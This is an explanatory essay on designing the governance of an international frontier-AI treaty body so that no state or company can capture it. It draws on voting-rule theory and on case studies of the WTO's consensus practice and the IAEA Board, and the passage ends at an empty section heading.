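# How an international AI treaty body could be governed so that no single nation or company controls it

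## What a treaty body is and how one can be captured

An international organisation is a standing body in which at least three governments make decisions together under written rules. A treaty body is an international organisation that governments found by treaty and give its own organs, budget and powers. Examples include the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Several governments and researchers want something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some call for a United Nations convention, and the World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

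A treaty body for AI could set limits on what developers may train or release, inspect data centres, license the largest projects, assess the evidence on risks, or run a joint research project. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them under seven models, from scientific panels to agencies that enforce restrictions. Control of a licensing body matters more than control of a panel that summarises research, because the panel can embarrass a government but the licensing body could hold back one country's companies while approving another's.

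### The three organs

*How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (Hooghe and Marks, 2017) draws on a study of 76 organisations to describe the basic layout that most treaty bodies share. Every member state sits in the plenary, often called an assembly or conference. The plenary normally makes the final decisions on who may join, changes to the treaty and general policy, and it usually helps to choose the other organs. It meets only for short sessions, generally once or twice a year.

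Between those sessions, a smaller council, sometimes called a board, directs the organisation's political work. It drafts the budget, appoints officials, issues guidelines and supervises how the plenary's decisions are carried out. The secretariat consists of the permanent staff and their head, who owe their duty to the organisation, not to their home states. They collect information, prepare meetings, frame the agenda and, where the treaty provides for it, check whether members keep their promises.

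Formal rank is therefore a poor guide to who has control. A plenary that meets for a few weeks a year mostly votes on papers that other people wrote. Developers release new AI models every few months, so an AI plenary that met once a year would leave most urgent decisions to the council and the staff.

Many organisations depart from this layout. In 2010, ten of the 76 had a single body that acted as both plenary and council, and in nineteen the secretariat also held some executive power. Twenty-seven had no independent body to settle disputes, so a member that thought a decision broke the treaty had nowhere to appeal.

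Members of a plenary almost always vote as their governments instruct them. During the 1945 negotiations to found UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, France proposed that plenary delegates serve in a personal capacity, but the other states refused. Hooghe and Marks found no other organisation in their sample that had come even that close to having an independent plenary. Council members, however, fairly often serve as trustees, free to use their own judgement. Anyone who wants independent people inside an AI body would therefore do better to seek places for them in the council and the secretariat than in the plenary.

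### The channels of capture

A treaty body is captured when one state, bloc or company controls its decisions against the purpose its members gave it. A body founded to inspect every large AI developer would be captured, for example, if it stopped inspecting those from one country. Influence alone is not capture, since members may openly agree to give the largest payer the most votes, and that payer may then legitimately get its way often.

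Voting is the obvious way to capture a treaty body, and the one that scholars study most. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, an influential theory of why such bodies differ, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal say that control also depends on how key officials are elected and where the money comes from, but they concentrate on voting because it is easy to observe. A government that wants to capture an organisation has no reason to limit itself to voting.

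Even when a captor works through votes, it rarely needs a majority. If the body's purpose is to act, the captor needs only enough votes to block action. Five states friendly to the captor control an inspectorate if it cannot open an inspection without their consent, even if every other member objects.

Funding is a less visible means of control. Members pay assessed contributions, which are fees set by an agreed scale, and a large contributor can apply pressure by delaying its payment or threatening to. Many organisations also take earmarked contributions, which are voluntary payments for a purpose the donor chooses. If an AI body had a budget of $100 million and $80 million of it was earmarked, the plenary could vote for any programme but could allocate only $20 million. The donors would in effect have decided how to spend the rest without a vote.

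Control over appointments can also lead to capture, because the head of the secretariat hires the inspectors and shapes the agenda. Hooghe and Marks record separately who proposes candidates and who appoints them, and control of the shortlist can matter more than the final vote. A head who hopes for a second term also needs the support of states whose conduct the staff may have to criticise. At lower levels, governments can lend officials to the secretariat while keeping control of their salaries and future careers, which gives those officials a reason to favour the government they will depend on after the posting ends.

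Control of information may be the most serious way to capture an AI treaty body. Council members vote on the facts they have, but the developer of a frontier model, and perhaps the developer's government, holds the facts about what the model can do, how much computing power went into it, and which safety tests it failed. *International AI Institutions* reports a related objection to copying the UN's climate panel: climate scientists work with rich data, but researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get access to the data they need. A treaty body that could not run its own tests would have to rely on what developers and governments told it.

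The host state has power over a treaty body that other members lack. Delegates need its visas, staff live under its laws except where an agreement exempts them, and the buildings and networks are on its territory. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva, but a secure laboratory full of AI chips would be much harder to move.

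Finally, a state can threaten to leave, or never to join. Koremenos and colleagues argue that states whose money or conduct is vital to an institution will demand more say in it, and that the others will grant this to keep them in. Their example is the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A state can also move an issue to another institution without resigning from the first. The countries that produce most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization, where enforcement was stronger. In AI, the threat to stay out would be powerful because a body without the United States or China would have few frontier developers to inspect.

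### States and companies

Companies almost never have a vote. Governments choose the delegates in nearly all the plenaries that Hooghe and Marks examined. The International Labour Organization is the striking exception, because trade unions and business associations select half the voting members of its conference. Private individuals can also take part in other ways, such as by sitting on a governing board. CABI, an intergovernmental organisation for agricultural science, has had a board separate from its member states since 1990. Six of the board's nine members sit as private individuals with backgrounds in business, government or science.

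A company that wants control will usually bypass the vote. It can persuade its home government, whose delegate then presents the company's interest as the nation's. It can supply the test results the council relies on, pay for a programme, lend engineers to a secretariat that cannot match their salaries, or hire officials when they leave. Voting thresholds do not protect against most of this. If a developer wrote the test that inspectors use, it makes little difference whether the council adopts the results by a simple majority or by two-thirds. The useful defences are the body's own laboratory, limits on private money, and rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs officials can take after leaving.

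A state and a company can also capture the body together. If the largest developers are based in one country, and its government regards their lead as a national asset, both the government and the companies may want to keep inspectors out.

However, a treaty body that shuts companies out altogether can lose useful expertise. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly 30 organisations increased their output of decisions between 1980 and 2011. Access for outside groups, including campaigners, scientists and businesses, was associated with faster growth where states had given up more of their vetoes. The paper's explanation is that outsiders bring expertise and resources that organisations often lack. But it counted decisions without assessing whose interests they served, so its results cannot distinguish useful advice from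 capture.

### The decision rules

Unanimity requires every member to vote in favor, while consensus requires only that no member present formally objects. An absent or silent state therefore blocks a decision under unanimity but not under consensus. Under either rule, a single member can block a decision by objecting. In 2011, Turkey blocked military planning for the Libya campaign at NATO, which decides by consensus, because it objected to France's wish to keep political control outside the alliance.

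A simple majority is more than half the votes. A qualified majority is any higher threshold, such as two-thirds or 85%. The count usually covers members "present and voting", which excludes those who abstain. A veto is a named member's right to block a decision alone, whatever the count. In the UN Security Council, a substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

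With weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, generally according to what they pay or how much they use the service. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring dispute in which rich states ask for more power because they contribute more, and poor states answer that sovereign states are equals. One way to settle it is a double majority, which requires a decision to win in each of two or more groups, or on two different counts. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note, gives the example of the Council of the European Union, where most decisions need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. The Treaty on European Union adds that a blocking minority must contain at least four members, so three large countries cannot stop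 a decision by themselves.

| Rule | What a proposal needs | Who can block it, if 35 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | A yes from every member | Any 1 member |
| Consensus | No formal objection from anyone present | Any 1 member present |
| Two-thirds majority | 24 yes votes | 12 members |
| Simple majority | 18 yes votes | 18 members |
| Weighted voting | A set share of the weighted votes | Depends on the weights |
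| Double majority | A majority in each group | A blocking minority in any one group |
| Veto | The normal threshold and no veto | Any 1 veto holder, or a normal blocking minority |

The numbers for equal votes follow from a short formula. Let m be the number of votes cast and t the threshold. A proposal passes with k votes, where k is t times m, rounded up to a whole number. It fails if m − k + 1 members vote against it. With 35 votes and a two-thirds rule, t times m is 23.33, so 24 votes pass a proposal and 35 − 24 + 1 = 12 block it. (A simple majority needs more than half, so when m is even k is half of m plus one.)

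Abstentions make it easier to block a decision when the treaty requires two-thirds of members present and voting, because a proposal then needs at least two yes votes for every no. If all 35 members vote, 12 are needed to block. If 12 abstain, only 23 votes remain, and 8 are enough. A state trying to stop an inspection can therefore find 8 governments willing to oppose it in public and persuade 12 more to abstain, which is a much smaller favour to ask. This tactic doesn't work where the treaty requires two-thirds of all members, because an abstention then has the same effect as a no.

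### Votes and voting power

Weighted votes are harder to read, because a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its voting power, meaning how often its vote can change the result. Take three members, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a quota of 51 to pass. Three combinations win:

- A and B, with 99 votes. If either leaves, the proposal fails.
- A and C, with 51 votes. Again, neither can leave.
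- A, B and C, with 100 votes. Here only A is essential, since A can win with either partner, but B and C together have just 50.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, counts how often each member is essential. A is essential three times, B once and C once, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. C, with one vote, has as much power as B, with 49. A also has an effective veto, because no combination wins without it.

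If the quota rises by one vote, to 52, A and C together no longer reach it. The only winning combinations are A with B and all three together. A and B are essential in both, and C is essential in neither, so A and B each have half the power and C has none, although nobody's votes have changed. Negotiators who focus on vote shares and then pick a round number for the threshold may be neglecting the more important choice.

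The index is limited because it treats every combination of members as equally likely, while real states have allies and debts. If C depends on A for its defence, A effectively controls C's fifth of the power.

### Which rules states choose

Under each of these rules, protecting members from one another also lets each member block action. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the great powers. They argue that it is hard to design a voting system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests, and that all the major existing systems are unsatisfactory in some way. As the required majority rises, decisions become harder to reach because more states must agree, but the danger of exploitation falls because fewer states can be outvoted. An AI body could therefore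 be captured by a coalition that can push decisions through if the threshold is low, or by a single state that prefers inaction if it is high.

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Of these, 44% chose majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity or consensus, and 18% weighted voting. The figures cover only the rule that each organisation's highest organ uses for ordinary business, so they omit rules such as a special majority for the budget or a veto in the council.

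The predicted chance that an organisation would choose weighted voting was 76 percentage points higher if it was a bank or fund, 30 points higher if it dealt in a single commodity such as oil, and 8 points higher if its founders included a great power. Banks, funds and commodity organisations can't work without the states that hold the money or the commodity, so those states can demand more votes as a condition of joining. For organisations concerned with international security, the predicted chance of unanimity was 48 points higher, which fits the idea that governments guard their veto most closely where they have most to lose. Unanimity became less likely as the number of founders grew. Among organisations with none of these special features, about half of those with five founders would choose unanimity, a quarter of those with fifteen, and almost none of those with more than forty.

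Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, likewise link giving up the national veto to the difficulty of cooperation among many members. There is some evidence that giving it up at least makes an organisation more active. In the 30 organisations that Sommerer and colleagues followed, the number of decisions grew faster over the long run where vetoes were weaker.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) had reached similar expectations from game theory. In *Rational Design*, they conjectured that each state's control falls as membership grows, that unequal contributions lead to unequal control, and that states keep more power to block decisions when they are unsure about the future. They compared these conjectures with eight case studies by other scholars and called the findings on control "sparse". Two cases supported the conjecture about uncertainty, and one gave modest support to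 the conjecture about contributions. In that case, the European Payments Union was set up with American money after the Second World War, and the United States obtained majority rule on its managing board, though each European government kept a veto over the board's decisions in the parent organisation. The only case that tested the conjecture about membership contradicted it. States kept their individual control over civil aviation even as more of them took part, because airlines mattered to them for prestige and security.

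A formal voting rule affects decisions even where members seldom vote. Payton, in earlier work on why organisations add consensus procedures to a voting rule, argues that states bargain in "the shadow of the vote", meaning that they know who would win a ballot and settle accordingly. At the Inter-American Development Bank, which takes most decisions by consensus, loan proposals have been dropped because they would have lost a formal vote.

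An AI body with a wide membership would fit several of these patterns, which favour different voting rules. Its size would favour majority voting. Its bearing on security and the uncertainty about where the technology is going would favour vetoes, and the few states with frontier developers could ask for extra votes as a condition of joining. The aviation case is only one example, but it gives reason to doubt that large numbers alone would persuade those states to give up a veto.

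## The World Trade Organization and decisions by consensus

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the treaties that limit tariffs and other trade barriers, and it hears disputes about them. In practice, each of its 166 members can veto almost any decision, although the WTO's founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement (1994), gives them no such veto. Under the treaty, members first seek consensus, and if they cannot reach it, the matter "shall be decided by voting". Each member has one vote, and a majority of the votes cast is usually enough. Some decisions need a larger majority, such as two-thirds to pass the budget or admit a new member, and three-quarters to waive an obligation or settle what the treaty means.

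Members almost never hold these votes, and they made decisions by consensus even before the WTO existed. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty from which the WTO grew, provided only for voting and did not contain the word "consensus", according to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005). Its members came to work by consensus anyway, and the 1994 treaty kept both methods. It also made them very hard to change, because an amendment to Article IX, which sets out how the WTO makes decisions, takes effect only when every member has accepted it. Members have approved amendments and new agreements by consensus, but the whole membership has never ratified one, according to Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023).

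The WTO has no smaller council in which a majority could act. All 166 members sit in the Ministerial Conference, which meets about every two years, and in the General Council, which runs the organisation between those meetings. The General Council also meets as the Dispute Settlement Body.

### What small and large states get from the rule

Some of the WTO's poorest members defend consensus most firmly. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026), a survey for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, lists the African Group, the least developed countries, the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group and India among those who want to keep the rule without qualification.

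Small states' preference for consensus is a little surprising, because with one vote each they could do well in a ballot. Among 166 members, 56 can block a decision that needs two-thirds of them, and 42 can block one that needs three-quarters. The African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group, with 64 WTO members, could block either, and the 44 least developed countries could block the second. But a bloc protects a state only while the bloc agrees with it, and members of these blocs often disagree. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) observes that 40 of the 64 ACP members have joined an agreement on investment, while the group's own reform paper dwells on the damage such agreements might do. Under consensus, a small state can block a decision even without its allies.

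A state can also use its veto to bargain over other issues. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States wanted members to extend their promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. The German broadcaster DW reported that Brazil objected in protest over a separate dispute about agriculture.

Large states keep much of their influence because 166 delegations cannot draft a text together, so a smaller group has to write it before the rest can object. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) describes how informal small-group consultations and non-binding "takeaways" from breakout sessions shaped the plans for reform talks after Yaoundé. A delegation that was absent when others made the compromises can usually only accept the whole text or block it. Large missions can send someone to every group, but small ones can't,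 and a delegation that misses a meeting in effect consents because silence counts as agreement. *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (Trade β Blog, 2026) reports that several small missions complained in October 2026 that there were too many reform meetings.

Objecting alone is also harder for some states than for others. After the Yaoundé conference, the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking a deal that the other 164 members accepted. *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026), in the newsletter Geneva Watch, reported that Turkey dropped its objection in May, leaving Brazil alone. Turkey may have had other reasons, but isolation clearly worries governments. India blocked the investment agreement at the same conference. In *WTO’s MC14 Ends in Deadlock,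 Exposes Deep Fault Lines*, the former Indian trade official Srivastava (2026) approved of the block but warned India against being seen to stand alone. The United States, by contrast, has held out alone against more than a hundred members on one question for years.

### How one member stopped the appeals

The Appellate Body is the WTO's court of appeal. When one WTO member accuses another of breaking the rules, a temporary panel hears the case, and either side may then appeal on points of law. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three of its members hear each appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints Appellate Body members for four years and may reappoint them once, as the WTO explains on its website.

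The WTO's treaty on disputes requires members to fill vacancies on the Appellate Body as they arise. But the same treaty requires the Dispute Settlement Body to make these appointments by consensus. Members cannot vote if consensus fails, because a footnote to Article IX of the WTO Agreement exempts the Dispute Settlement Body's decisions from the ordinary voting rule.

The negotiators had seen the danger of a veto elsewhere in the same system, so they reversed the consensus rule for setting up panels and adopting rulings. Each goes ahead unless every member present agrees to stop it, so a losing state can't block a ruling unless the winner agrees. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to a panel on its extra duties on Brazilian goods, but the reversed rule allows only one such objection, and Brazil will get its panel if it asks again. The negotiators did not apply the reversed rule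 to appointments.

The blockage began in 2017, when two members' terms ended and a third member resigned, leaving four. The United States at first objected that members were still ruling on cases after their terms had ended, and said it would not agree to start selecting new members until other governments dealt with this (Raja, 2017, *US again blocks AB selection process from going forward*). In May 2018 the body's chair said that after more than a year of meetings, governments still could not agree even to begin the selection (Bhatia, 2018).

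Meanwhile, the remaining members' terms expired, as *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), describes. In December 2019 the Appellate Body had only one member left, and it needed three to hear a case. A year later it had none.

Panels still issue rulings, but a ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending. A state that loses can therefore block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court with no judges, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". Any member can do this, so by refusing to appoint judges the United States also gave every other government a way to escape a ruling.

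At the meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the selection start. It was the group's 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The US complaint is now much broader than in 2017. The United States argues that the judges created rights and obligations that are not in the agreements, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

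Those 132 members are about 80% of the total, enough to meet any voting threshold in the Marrakesh Agreement short of unanimity. *Breaking the impasse of appointing members of the WTO Appellate Body*, a law journal article, considers whether the General Council could make the appointments itself by majority vote. Governments worry that this would damage consensus and remove the pressure for reform, so the article suggests appointing fewer than seven judges. The members that want the court back have not tried to force a vote, despite their large majority.

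### Ways around a blocker

Some members have instead rebuilt the appeal stage among themselves. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, participants agree that arbitrators will hear appeals against panel rulings in disputes between them. The arrangement relies on an existing article of the disputes treaty that lets two parties choose arbitration, so participants don't need other members' consent. It does not cover disputes with states that have not joined, including the United States.

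Some members can also write new rules among themselves, in what trade diplomats call a "plurilateral" agreement. It binds only those who join, but adding it to the WTO's treaty framework requires consensus, and the treaty does not allow a vote instead. One such agreement, on investment, has 131 participants, 79% of the membership. They have asked twelve times to add it, and other members have refused each time, at least once with India as the only objector. India argues that investment lies outside the WTO's remit and that agreements among only some members undermine a system meant for everyone.

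After being refused approval twice, participants in a separate agreement on electronic commerce decided to go ahead without it. The agreement had 67 participants by October 2026, and the WTO's Director-General agreed to act as its depositary, the official who keeps the signed documents. The United States objected that the Director-General had no authority to do so, and the European Union said the Director-General did. On Naidu's reading, participants would need the consent of the full membership to use the WTO's dispute system.

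Still, *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*, a commentary from Bocconi University's IEP@BU, argues that the e-commerce agreement may leave the trading system better off despite the failed conference. That is plausible for trade, where 67 countries gain from common rules even if the others stay away. Common safety limits on frontier AI would achieve less if the country with the leading developers stayed away.

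The remaining proposals would change how consensus itself works. Naidu sorts them by what each would require in law:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What would change | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the existing vote | Australia | Members vote when consensus fails | No amendment, if others accept Australia's reading |
| "Responsible consensus" | European Union; Switzerland has a similar idea | A member justifies its objection, or does not object if its interests are unaffected and it has nothing to implement | An understanding among members, or a disputed reinterpretation |
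| Tiers of consensus | Australia | Procedural matters pass unless there is sustained opposition from an important part of those concerned | A disputed reinterpretation, or an amendment that all accept |
| Critical mass | Argentina, United States | An agreement with enough participants can enter the WTO over an objection | An amendment that all accept |

An official interpretation of the treaty needs the support of only three-quarters of the members, but the treaty forbids them to use interpretations to undermine the rules on amendment. States that want to keep the veto could therefore challenge an interpretation that removed it. They could also block an amendment, which would need their consent.

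"Responsible consensus" might help with the investment agreement, since India would not have to implement it, although India would no doubt argue that the agreement affects its interest in the system as a whole. The approach would do little for the Appellate Body. The United States already gives its reasons at length, and it has lost cases there, so other members could hardly claim that its interests are unaffected.

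### The reform talks after Yaoundé

Ministers had hoped to leave Yaoundé with at least a short joint statement on reform and a plan for further talks, but they got neither. The United States would not endorse the reform text without the e-commerce decision, according to CER's *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (2026), so the dispute over customs duties blocked both. The United States blamed Brazil and Turkey, while Third World Network (2026), a development campaign group, blamed the United States and wrote that the conference had shown "how effectively a single member can prevent" results.

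The American offer on e-commerce lapsed in May, with Brazil still opposed. The US ambassador told the General Council that any future negotiations at the WTO would be plurilateral (Barloon, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting*). The United States and more than a dozen other members then promised not to charge one another the duties.

New reform talks began in June under four ambassadors, one of whom is responsible for decision-making. Members broadly agree that consensus should stay but disagree about most of the details, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). The WTO (2026) reported that in October members discussed papers on decision-making from China, India and the United Kingdom, and supported more small-group meetings as long as these were transparent and representative. One expert called the ambassadors' October reports "soul destroying reading", according to Trade β Blog's *Talks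 rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

On 30 November the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said that no area had yet returned to substantive negotiations (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. Separate talks on the dispute system have not gone beyond information sessions this autumn. One session covered a proposal to make panel rulings final, which would end appeals and so remove the need to fill the empty court.

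### Whether consensus prevents capture

Consensus is a very good defence against a state that wants to impose something on others. The United States has the world's largest economy and had the support of 163 other members in Yaoundé, but two objectors still blocked the promise it wanted about customs duties.

Deciding by consensus does not protect an institution from a state that wants it to stop working. WTO members created a court of appeal and a duty to keep it staffed, and 132 of them still want it, but the United States has kept it shut since 2019. The United States has therefore captured this part of the WTO, without needing to win a vote, because it has defeated the purpose the members agreed on.

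The United States says it blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body because the judges had already abandoned the purpose members agreed on. This account has some merit, and the decision rules are partly to blame. A ruling took effect unless every member rejected it, and correcting the judges through an official interpretation required the support of three-quarters of the members. A government that thought the court was overreaching therefore had few ordinary remedies, and blocking appointments was the only step it could take alone.

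Defenders of consensus reply that voting would make matters worse, because an outvoted major power would leave or ignore the result. If the 132 members had appointed judges over American objections, the United States might well have disregarded their rulings. Members who wanted appeals among themselves can already have them through the interim arrangement. The argument is even stronger for AI, because so few countries have frontier developers.

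But a veto has not kept the United States fully engaged either. Barloon told the other members in May that the United States "will not sit idly and wait for 166 Members to agree". The fear of losing a major power is also at most a reason to give major powers a veto, which is not what the African Group wants when it defends consensus.

The case for consensus is much stronger for new obligations than for routine appointments. A state may reasonably refuse to be bound by a rule it never accepted, but it has less justification for keeping a post empty after agreeing to create it. An AI treaty body could require consensus for new limits on developers but apply the WTO's reversed rule to inspectors and judges, so that a nominee from an independent selection panel takes office unless every member objects. Its treaty could also let officials serve until their successors arrive. The Appellate Body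 let departing judges finish their cases only under its own working procedures, and this practice was the first thing the United States objected to.

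## The International Atomic Energy Agency and its board

In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority to prevent any nation from building a bomb on its own. It would control the world's uranium, run every dangerous nuclear activity itself, and inspect countries for secret work. A state that broke the rules could not veto its punishment, so the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, would have had to give up their veto in this one field.

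The Soviet Union objected that the United States would hold a majority. At the time, most UN members sided with Washington, so a body without vetoes would in practice have done what the Americans wanted. The timetable also favored the United States, which would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to let inspectors in first. Soviet diplomats proposed banning the weapons at the start and insisted on keeping the veto. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and the talks petered out over the next few years.

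*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One attributes the plan's failure to Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

Both governments had valid concerns about the veto. A veto over punishment would have let the most likely offenders block penalties against themselves, but majority rule would have subjected Soviet laboratories to the decisions of an American-led bloc. Abolishing the veto might have changed less than Baruch hoped, since a vote could not have forced a great power to accept a serious penalty without a war.

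### What governments settled for in 1957

A decade later, governments avoided the quarrel by asking for much less. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that states do not turn it into weapons. Under the IAEA's Statute, which took effect in 1957, members keep their own reactors and uranium, though they may choose to hand material to the Agency. Inspectors can enter a country only if its government has asked for the Agency's help or agreed to inspections. The Statute does not let one member demand an inspection of another, a right that the chemical weapons treaty later granted.

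The founders also made sure that no single power could stop the Agency from starting. The Statute would take effect once 18 countries had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the Agency could start even if any two of those five stayed out.

Most inspections are now carried out under a later agreement, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the Agency's checks on all their nuclear material.

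### Who sits on the board

Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference can discuss anything within the Agency's remit, but on most matters it can only make recommendations. It can send a budget back but does not write one, and it approves a Director General whom the Board of Governors has already chosen. The Board makes most of the important decisions, and each of its 35 members also has one vote.

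Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear industries. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If those ten leave out any of eight world regions, it also designates the most advanced member from each missing region, which in practice adds three. The Conference elects the other 22. Twenty of these seats follow regional quotas, from five for Latin America to one for the Far East, and two rotate among groups of regions. Elected states serve two years and cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. Designated states serve one year but can return indefinitely, so the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom in effect have permanent seats, although the Statute does not name them.

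An advantage of choosing members by technical rank instead of naming countries is that a country that catches up can claim a seat without an amendment. But the Statute does not define "most advanced", so someone has to decide what it means. Laura Rockwood of the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, told delegates in 2025 that informal understandings among members shape how each region fills its designated seats.

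Developing countries have wanted more Board seats since before the Agency existed. According to VCDNP's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a history of these negotiations, the Board grew from 23 members to 35. It has stayed at 35 since an amendment took effect around 1990, although the Agency's membership has kept growing. The Conference approved a further enlargement in 1999, but it is still not in force. An amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of all Agency members, so inaction by a government has the same effect as refusal. Twelve Agency members belong to no regional group and therefore cannot sit on the Board.

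| Decision | Who takes it | Votes needed, not counting abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a state broke its obligations | Board | Simple majority |
| Reporting that state to the Security Council | Board | Simple majority |
| Amount of the budget | Board, then Conference | Two-thirds in each |
| Choice of Director General | Board, then Conference | Two-thirds in the Board, then a simple majority |
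| Suspending a member's rights | Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Two-thirds |
| Amending the Statute | Conference, then national governments | Two-thirds, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members |

When all 35 members vote, any 12 can block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority, so the 13 designated states could block a budget or a candidate for Director General if they acted together. The 22 elected states could do the same, but they would need the votes of at least two designated states to approve either one. On ordinary questions, including whether a country has broken its obligations, the elected states have enough votes to decide by themselves.

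### The Director General and the staff

The Director General serves for four years and hires the staff. WikiLeaks' *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA94* (2009), a leaked message from the American mission in Vienna, describes how the Board chose a Director General that year. The leading candidate needed two-thirds of the votes cast in a yes-or-no vote. If that candidate fell short, the Board voted on the next one under the same rule. A candidate therefore must be acceptable to a wide group of states, but no single state can keep the post empty the way the United States has kept seats empty on the WTO's Appellate Body.

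The Statute forbids the Director General and staff to "seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency", and members promise not to try to influence them. This protects the staff from individual governments but not from the Board, because the Director General works under the Board's "authority" and "control". A bloc with a stable majority on the Board could therefore legally direct the staff.

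A promise not to take instructions also does little to limit the influence of personal ambition. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, is running for UN Secretary-General, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a candidate for that post. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that three of the five discouraged Grossi's candidacy in a secret straw poll on 30 November. This is not evidence that the campaign has affected the Agency's work. Still, the head of an inspectorate should not need a favour from governments that have a stake in its findings, and a treaty could prevent this by barring the head from seeking another international post for some years.

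### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

When inspectors believe that a state has broken its obligations, they report to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. A government therefore cannot suppress a report by winning over the Director General, although a compliant one might still affect what the inspectors write. If the Board finds a breach, it must call on the state to correct it and must report the matter to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

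The Statute sets no deadline for that last step, and the Board has treated it as a separate decision. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Security Council until September 2026. In June 2026, the Board passed a resolution that demanded access for inspectors but did not refer Iran to the Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

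The Agency has few penalties of its own. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of material the Agency supplied, and the Conference can suspend a member's rights. These measures would have little effect on a state that can enrich its own uranium. Anything stronger, such as economic sanctions, has to come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it.

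The Security Council's response to a referral depends on its members' alliances. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. When the Board referred Iran again in 2026, Russia and China voted against the referral and condemned it in a joint statement with Iran. The Arms Control Association therefore considers action by the Council unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Enforcement of the Agency's findings is thus still subject to the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

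### The votes on Iran

The Board has now found Iran in breach twice and reported it to the Security Council twice.

| Date | Decision | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Breach found | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reported to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Breach found | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| September 2026 | Reported to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

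With the same votes, all four resolutions would have failed under a consensus rule but easily passed under a rule requiring two-thirds of the votes cast. If the Statute had required two-thirds of the whole Board, which is 24 votes, only the 2006 referral would have passed, and the 2026 resolution would have failed by one vote.

Because abstentions do not count, a resolution needs only more yes votes than no votes. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany proposed the 2026 referral, and Russia, China and Niger opposed it. If everyone else had abstained, the four sponsors could have won by four votes to three. In fact, 19 other states joined them, so it is hard to call the result the work of a small bloc. But if an AI body copied the rule, a few states could sometimes decide for the whole board while most members abstained. Requiring yes votes from more than half of the whole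 board, here 18, would prevent this. All four resolutions would have met that test, although the one in June 2025 would have had only one vote to spare.

### Iran's charge and the Agency's answer

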